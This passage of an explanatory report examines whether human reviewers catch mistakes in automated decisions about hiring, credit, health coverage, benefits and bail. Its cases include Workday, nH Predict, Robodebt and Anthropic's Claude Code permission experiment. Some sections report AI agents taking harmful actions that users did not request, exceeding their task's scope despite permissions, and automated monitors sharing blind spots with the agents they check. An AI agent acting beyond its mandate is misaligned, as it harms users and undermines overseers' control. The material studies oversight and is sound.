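- In March 2026 she held that the federal age law lets job applicants, and not only employees, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that Workday had cited two federal appeals courts that took the opposite view. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.
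- In June she let claims under California law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that she also kept a disability claim by Jill Hughes, another applicant. Hughes alleges that such tools can screen people out over signs of illness, such as a period of medical leave.
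- In the same ruling she dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans, because the applicants had not asked for permission to add it.

On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse the applicants' request for a much larger class action over race, sex, age and disability. It argues that its customers use the tools so differently that one trial could not answer the question for everybody. The applicants reply that Workday uses the same screening design for all its customers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Lin plans a hearing on the class action in March.

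After more than three years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, or how much of the decision they made. In her 2025 order, Lin left open what counts as a recommendation. She asked whether anything below "strong" amounted to denying a recommendation, and told the two sides to work it out.

It would help to know how often recruiters interviewed people the software had labelled "low". If they did so regularly, Workday's claim that its customers are in control is more believable, and it is harder to show that the labels caused the rejections. If they almost never did, the recruiters' formal authority made little difference. Lin has said the applicants can try to prove disparate impact with common evidence, however much weight each employer gave the scores, but she said this before seeing most of that evidence.

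If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group, its members could still sue individually. Few are likely to, since one applicant can point only to her own rejections, and evidence of disparate impact comes from comparing many people. Many applicants also don't know that an employer used AI, which may be why there have been so few lawsuits about these tools, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

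### Credit: a prediction and a cut-off

A credit score is mostly a prediction. The lender's software uses data such as an applicant's past payments and current debts to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. If the lender gives her the loan, it later finds out whether she repaid and can check the model against that result. A shop that decides what it owes a customer who was ill has no such result to check its decision against.

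The decision then depends on a cut-off. Suppose the lender gains G if she repays and loses L if she doesn't. A loan is profitable on average if

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L)

If the lender would earn £400 on a repaid loan and lose £3,600 on a default, the cut-off is a default risk of 400 / (400 + 3,600), or 10%. The lender should accept an applicant with a 9% risk and refuse one with an 11% risk.

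This cut-off involves a judgement, like the one for the shop's fraud score. The formula counts only the lender's money, so it gives no weight to how a refusal harms a person who would have repaid.

Underwriters can override credit scores. Lenders call it a low-side override when an underwriter approves someone whose score is too low, and a high-side override when she refuses someone whose score is good enough. A lender can check its low-side overrides later by seeing who repaid, but it can't check the high-side ones, because those applicants never got the loan. Overrides also make favouritism possible, so a lender that permits them should record who gets them and why.

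Decisions made after the loan begins leave more room for judgement. If a borrower loses her job and asks to pause her payments, a model can predict whether she will recover financially, but it can't settle how long the lender should wait or how much interest to forgive. The UK's financial regulator requires lenders to treat borrowers in arrears with "forbearance and due consideration". This standard requires leniency but doesn't specify how much, so lenders have what Dworkin calls weak discretion.

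Disputed records also need judgement, because a credit score is calculated as if the record were correct. A missed payment may be the bank's mistake, or an abusive partner may have run up the debt. In the UK, a borrower can add a short explanation, called a notice of correction, to her credit file. It helps only if a person, or a system that can weigh an explanation, reads it before the lender decides.

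The same automated action can be trivial for one customer and serious for another. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, highlights the ICO's example of a frozen bank account. A customer with savings elsewhere may barely notice, but one whose rent is due tomorrow could lose her home. In its draft guidance, the ICO encourages banks to give both customers the same safeguards unless they can reliably tell them apart. A company that only supplies scores may also be responsible, as the EU's highest court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

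### Health care: a guide or a decision?

UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to project how many days of care patients will need in a nursing facility, often after a hospital stay. These patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the algorithm to wrongfully deny care. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company broke its contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the dispute is about whether those employees and doctors actually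 made them.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

A doctor's signature on every refusal would not show how much freedom she had to decide otherwise. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more room in a single case, but they would have had to offset an extra week for one patient with shorter stays for others. Such a target gives staff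 a reason to agree with the algorithm, even if their job descriptions allow them to overrule it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth's services and its nH Predict program. The increase fits the families' account, but it could also have happened if UnitedHealth had decided to become stricter and adopted the program as part of that policy.

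The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help distinguish between these explanations. They include records going back to 2017, before nH Predict was introduced. They also include documents on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on how the company paid and assessed the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

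According to the families' original complaint, patients or their doctors won more than 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients who were refused appealed. The 90% figure may not hold for refusals that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if so few patients appeal, appeals can't correct many mistakes.

The case is still far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for expert evidence and for deciding whether the families can represent other patients. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were disputing a possible defence to one of the claims for damages. The families say that members overpaid for their insurance because of UnitedHealth's conduct. On that theory, a doctor's judgement is part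 of what members bought, so they lose something if a program replaces it, even if the program decides correctly.

### Who may say no to a patient

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, treats approvals and refusals of care differently. An insurer may use AI to help review a request for care, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The AI must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about groups.

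This is a sensible use of doctors' time, because a wrongful refusal can harm the patient while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. But the law can't guarantee that a doctor who signs a refusal has thought about it. The law would also have done little for the families suing UnitedHealth, even in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

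Medicare is testing a similar division of work in its traditional programme, which has usually paid for care without approving it first. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model began in six states in January 2026 and is meant to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, or provide the service first and face a review before Medicare pays.

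The weak point is that Medicare pays the reviewing companies a share of the money they save by preventing what it considers wasteful care, with adjustments for quality. A clinician at such a company can overrule a proposed refusal, but her employer may earn less when she does. We would need to know how often she disagrees with the software, and how often refused requests are approved when a doctor resubmits them, to judge whether she is a real check.

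In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers AI medical consultations, in which AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs when patients request it. A doctor made the original decision to prescribe, and the system is meant to refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

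A trial period like this is better than trusting the system from the first day, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If the system made a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. A perfect record would therefore be good evidence that the error rate is below roughly 1.2%, which could still mean up to 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals. The calculation assumes the reviewing doctors catch every error and that later patients resemble the first 250.

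In medicine, a wrong approval can be as dangerous as a wrong denial. A patient whose kidneys have got worse may receive a drug that is now dangerous for her, and she has no reason to complain because she got what she wanted. Utah's pilot still gives AI much narrower authority than it would have if it decided about nursing care. Most renewals continue a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, whereas two good doctors can easily disagree about whether an 84-year-old needs another week of rehabilitation.

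### Benefits: what the machines did and what officials did

The two best-known failures of automation in public benefits happened before agencies had language models. In both, people caused much of the harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as income in every fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was out of work. Unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes years later, the government demanded the money back.

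The software exercised no judgement. It did a sum that a clerk could have done, and the sum was no proof of a debt under Australian law. The harm therefore had three sources:

- The policy treated an average as evidence and made people disprove it. Each false debt would have been just as false if a clerk had worked it out by hand.
- Automation increased the scale and removed a check. The government went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week, partly because staff no longer had to ask employers for pay records.
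- Officials kept the scheme going. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts, and from 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled against it. The government neither appealed nor stopped.

In a 2021 judgment on a settlement, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

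In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to select claims with a high risk of error or fraud. The model was discriminatory because one of its inputs was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. An official then examined each selected claim. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why the model had given the claim a high score, so she did not know what specifically to check.

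People decided how harshly to punish parents. For years the Dutch tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 in childcare benefits and couldn't document a €500 contribution of her own might have to repay the full €10,000. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

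A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly between Dutch parents and others, but the tax authority would still have ruined families over small errors. A proportionate repayment rule would have prevented most of that harm, though not the discrimination. The case is also a reason not to rely on human involvement alone. Officials reviewed files and judges heard appeals, but for more than a decade few of them used their discretion to help.

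The table compares the decisions in all four domains.

| Decision | How open is it? | Can someone reverse it? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview for a job | Very | Rarely, once the employer has filled the post | Formally the hiring manager, but often the software for low scores |
| An ordinary loan application | Little, apart from the choice of cut-off | Partly, since the applicant can try another lender | Usually software, with an underwriter for exceptions |
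| Help for a borrower in hardship | Very | Partly, though missed payments can stay on her record | The lender's staff, within the regulator's rules |
| Payment for nursing care (nH Predict) | Very | The money, but not always the lost recovery | Clinical staff, according to UnitedHealth; the court has not decided |
| Approval of a treatment (WISeR) | Somewhat | Yes, by resubmitting, but with a delay | A licensed clinician for refusals |
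| A repeat prescription (Utah) | Little for a stable patient | The prescription, but not always the harm | The AI system after the first 250 in a drug class, unless it asks a doctor |
| A benefit debt (Robodebt) | Hardly at all, because the law required actual earnings | The money, but not the distress | Officials in law, but the software if the person didn't reply |
| A childcare benefit claim (Netherlands) | Somewhat, in whom to investigate and how much to reclaim | The money, but not the damage to the family | Officials, and then the courts |

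## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A person formally makes the final decision in most cases involving jobs, credit, care and benefits. This protects applicants and patients only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Reviewers should notice if the software overlooked evidence such as a hospital letter, applied the wrong policy, or treated two similar customers differently. But when the decision is subjective, a reviewer who would have chosen differently hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

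### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A clerk at the shop could miss a bad refusal in several ways. She may read the hospital letter but trust the AI's "refuse" more than her own reading, which is automation bias. After two hundred routine requests, she may approve the refusal without opening the letter, which is approval fatigue. Or, after years of approving the AI's suggestions, she may read the letter carefully but have lost the skill to make a good decision. A longer break would help with the fatigue but not with the lost skill.

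The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the software didn't flag.

Even experts miss the machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to rate, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers got 82.3% and 45.5% right. Some of that gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers, not just from wrong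 ones misleading them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts only the cases where someone abandoned a right answer for the software's wrong one.

Suggestions also affect decisions that have no right answer. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's. The model scored much better when the researchers tested it against those answers. A shop that asks a panel of managers to assess its agent should therefore collect their decisions before showing them the agent's, or it will mistake the agent's influence for agreement.

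People can also trust software too little, or adjust its advice unevenly. In an experiment reported in *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026), education experts corrected identical grading recommendations differently when they believed an AI had made them.

Approval fatigue depends more on the number of requests than on trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore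 reflect tiredness, even if it looks like growing trust in the agent.

The evidence that reviewers lose skill is thinner, at least for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper rather than an experiment, argues that long use of automation wears down the critical thinking that oversight needs. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* adds that credit analysts and claims specialists learned their judgement by doing junior work, which companies often automate first. If so, a company may have good reviewers for a few years but nobody trained to replace them.

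### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic ran an experiment on approval prompts before it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

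The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both blocked, only the testers blocked, only the automated check blocked, and neither blocked.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
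| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the company had required both the human tester and the check to approve a command before it ran, it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using the check alone. Adding the tester would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

The table also suggests that people and software had trouble with the same commands. The software check let 116 commands through. If the testers' failures were unrelated to the software's, the testers should have blocked about 13.6% of those, or 16 commands, but they blocked only 6. The numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence against the common assumption that a person will catch whatever the machine misses.

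About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. This fits approval fatigue, but the comparison is between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers failed to block the command even when they saw it early. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, or not understood the command.

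These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer prompts. It doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also paid to complete tasks in a test environment, and a developer might read more carefully when their own company's database is at stake.

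Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. The programmer Simon Willison finds it plausible that the check works better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm, so that less depends on review.

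The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, and a clerk who confirms refunds all day may well do the same. Its main limitation for subjective decisions is that there is a right answer to whether a command is dangerous, so it isn't evidence that an automated check could decide whether a hospital stay justifies a late refund.

### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

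Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and one likely reason is that a plan gives them more to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the information in different approval prompts and finds that plans and previews of file changes contain the most. The most common prompts contain the least, often just a raw command on a single line. Approving one familiar-looking line may run a long script that the user never sees.

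This suggests that a company should involve reviewers when they can see the reasons for a decision and still change its direction. For example, a manager reviewing a proposal to accept late returns after a hospital stay could ask about other illnesses, or about customers who were caring for someone in hospital.

Reviewing the plan isn't enough, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent can respect every permission and still exceed the scope of its task, so someone or something also has to check what it did. It suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help a tired reviewer focus on the few actions that can't. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), we know little about whether developers who review an agent's code closely also look closely at the actions it asks to take.

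### Do people and AI do better together?

Human reviewers can overrule an AI's correct answers as well as catch its mistakes. The fairest test is therefore whether a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used an effect size called Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

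g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the better of the two averages 80 points on a task with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of −0.23 means the combination averages 77.7.

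The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, combinations gained slightly (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Where people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

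| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who are bad at detecting fake reviews are presumably also bad at noticing when the AI has misjudged one. This is a problem for the common plan of adding a human reviewer when the stakes are high, because high stakes don't make the reviewer better at the task.

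In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Again, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. Only 171 results included the AI's score alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results than the first.

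"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a company often doesn't know in advance which is better. The experiments also needed a score for each answer's accuracy, speed or quality, so the results apply most directly to the factual parts of a subjective decision, such as whether a letter is genuine.

### When judges overrule the score

US courts offer some of the best evidence from real decisions because many of them give judges a risk score and record what the judges do with it. The scores come from statistical tools, not LLMs, and predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

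Virginia introduced risk scores for some offenders in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just above and below the cut-off for a recommendation of an alternative punishment. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges paid attention to the score but often departed from it, and fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

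Young defendants benefited most from the judges' discretion. They had high scores, because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges were often lenient with them. Using the scores still raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

If the goal is only to lock up those most likely to reoffend, this leniency towards young defendants is a mistake. It also helps explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending. But judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they think young people are less to blame. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the judges could accept the prediction and still make a different judgement. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) concludes that strictly following the algorithm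 would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

In the courts that responded most to the scores, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Racial disparities grew in those courts, although Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of a change statewide. A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions also found that low-risk offenders received less jail time but that Black offenders among them appeared to face discrimination, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*.

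Kentucky judges already had defendants' risk scores when setting bail. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations not to require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 50% in cases near the cut-off, although they gave judges no new information about the defendants. Another version of the paper reports an increase of 30–40%.

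Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected the judges' reputations. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame with whoever wrote it. A clerk could have the same incentive, since she risks little by agreeing with the shop's AI but has to explain herself if she overrules it and is wrong.

Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright attributes the gap mainly to differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. A court could hide a defendant's race from a judge who reads the same score differently by race, but that would not help if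 some courts ignore the advice for everybody.

Kentucky's judges also limited the reform's overall effect. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37.

None of this settles whether judges overrule scores well, because a judge may be pursuing a different goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem by studying bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge doesn't look worse just for releasing more people.

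When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm, though they had no more years of experience than their colleagues. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

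An organisation could use this result by finding out which of its reviewers improve decisions and sending them the difficult cases. Finding those reviewers requires a measure of success, which the bail court had but the refund desk mostly lacks.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input.

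He first argues that people can't do what these policies ask, because they follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and remain subject to automation bias even after training. He also sees a contradiction in the job, because agencies adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Second, the reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case it must be good enough to justify those changes. Pointing to the judge's discretion does not establish that the score is good enough.

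The reviewer also tends to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval. If the agency can't trust the algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

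He says his point about blame would hold even if reviewers were reliable. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is more open to challenge. He himself cites a child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, where overrides can be judged by whether they improve accuracy. But when Virginia's judges spared young defendants, they were applying a value that the score left out.

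Green would reply that the agency should build the missing value into the algorithm. That could work for a consideration as common and easy to record as age. It is much harder for the refund desk, which can't list in advance every good reason for missing a deadline. The case for a human reviewer is strongest there, but she still has to do the job well.

### What helps a reviewer do better

Defenders of human review say that most failures come from badly designed review. Green accepts that better design would probably help, and he mentions cognitive forcing, in which people decide before they see the software's suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that this method reduces over-reliance.

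Human reviewers don't always catch the machine's mistakes. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, physicians who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only 37.5% of the physicians said the AI had got worse, even when asked directly.

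The study was small, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and software seldom fails so abruptly. But it suggests that deciding first helps only if the reviewer can form a good opinion of her own. A clerk with the hospital letter in front of her probably can, so it still makes sense to hide the AI's suggestion until she has decided, but the shop should test this.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase it. For example, if the agent writes "the letter gives no dates", the clerk can check that in seconds, but she has nothing to check a statement like "the circumstances are not exceptional" against.

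Reviewers have more time for each case when they review fewer. Business Today describes a hypothetical team that goes from 50 decisions a day to 500. For one person working seven and a half hours, that cuts the time for each case from nine minutes to 54 seconds, which is barely enough to read a hospital letter. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 results, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to dividing the work, though they warn that it is only an association. If clerks review only the hard cases, however, they will never see an easy-looking case that the agent got wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would let them find such cases and keep in practice.

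Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies have reached different conclusions about how time pressure affects automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may stop careless overrides but also makes agreeing with the AI easier than correcting it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends making agreement take effort too, by requiring doctors to explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters a patient's record.

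A reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, and UK regulators look for this when they assess whether the review was meaningful. But authority isn't sufficient. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city were completely free to overrule the algorithm, and most of them used that freedom badly. Formal authority is also worth little if managers penalise people for using it, as may have happened under the alleged 1% target for UnitedHealth's staff.

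The best way to find out whether review works is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did this once in an experiment, and a company could do it every week. If the shop slips 40 flawed refusals into a month's work and its clerks catch 10, they probably miss most real errors of that kind too, however confident they feel. Planted cases can also serve as practice, as Business Today suggests, if the clerks learn afterwards which ones they missed.

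The planted mistakes have to be clear, such as a refusal that ignores a letter in the file or relies on a policy that doesn't exist. To check the clerks' judgement, the shop could give two of them the same open case, as the insurance company did with its underwriters, and clarify its policy where they disagree.

### Checking one AI with another

Because software doesn't get tired the way people do, a company may prefer to have a second AI review the first. This can work well for defined errors, as the 89% in Anthropic's experiment suggests. How much it helps in general depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

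Suppose an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and a second model checks its work. If the second model catches 90% of errors of every kind, 1% of cases end up wrong. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from an assumption the second model shares, so it catches none of those but still catches 90% of the rest. Then the shared assumption leaves 5% of cases wrong and the other missed errors add 0.5%, for a total of 5.5%.

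Using a model from another company may reduce this overlap but not remove it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit their AI agents' work, but warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. An AI reviewer can also rely too much on its tools, much as people do, a problem that *Trusting the Tool* investigates.

Ambiguous cases, which include most subjective decisions, are a particular weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems failed to recognise that some deliberately ambiguous requests went too far.

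## When does the law require a human?

Whether the law requires a human depends mostly on how seriously a decision affects someone, and hardly at all on how much judgement it takes. A bank whose software refuses a loan by formula usually has to offer the applicant a human review. A shop whose AI agent decides that a hospital stay doesn't excuse a late return usually doesn't have to, because losing £80 seldom affects anyone seriously enough. Where the law does require a human, a company that replaces its reviewers with a second AI system would break the law, even though the system may catch more mistakes.

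Legislators have used four different duties, and many laws combine them.

| Duty | When a person has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A human before the decision | In every case, before the decision takes effect | California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| A human on request afterwards | Only if the affected person asks | The UK's safeguards for automated decisions |
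| A human supervising the system | While the system runs, but not necessarily in each case | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| A ban on automated decisions | Whenever the company wants to make such a decision at all | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unless an exception applies |

A company can comply with a ban on automated decisions by having a person decide, so in practice a ban often works the same way as a duty to involve a person beforehand. Review on request protects only the people who ask for it. A supervisor who can switch off the whole system may never look at a particular refusal. The EU right to reach a person before signing a financial contract is even weaker, because that person only has to explain the product.

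### The EU's ban and its exceptions

A 1978 French law prohibited courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

To apply Article 22, a company has to answer these questions in order:

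1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing? EU regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a clerk who approves every score doesn't take the decision outside Article 22.
3. Does it have a legal effect, such as the loss of a benefit, or a similarly significant one? The GDPR's introduction gives the examples of an automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention.
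4. If all three answers are yes, does an exception apply? The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law must authorise it, or she must have given explicit consent.
5. Are the safeguards in place? A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.
6. Does the decision use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity? If so, the company also needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

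A lender that qualifies for the contract exception therefore no longer faces a ban, and only has to provide a person on request.

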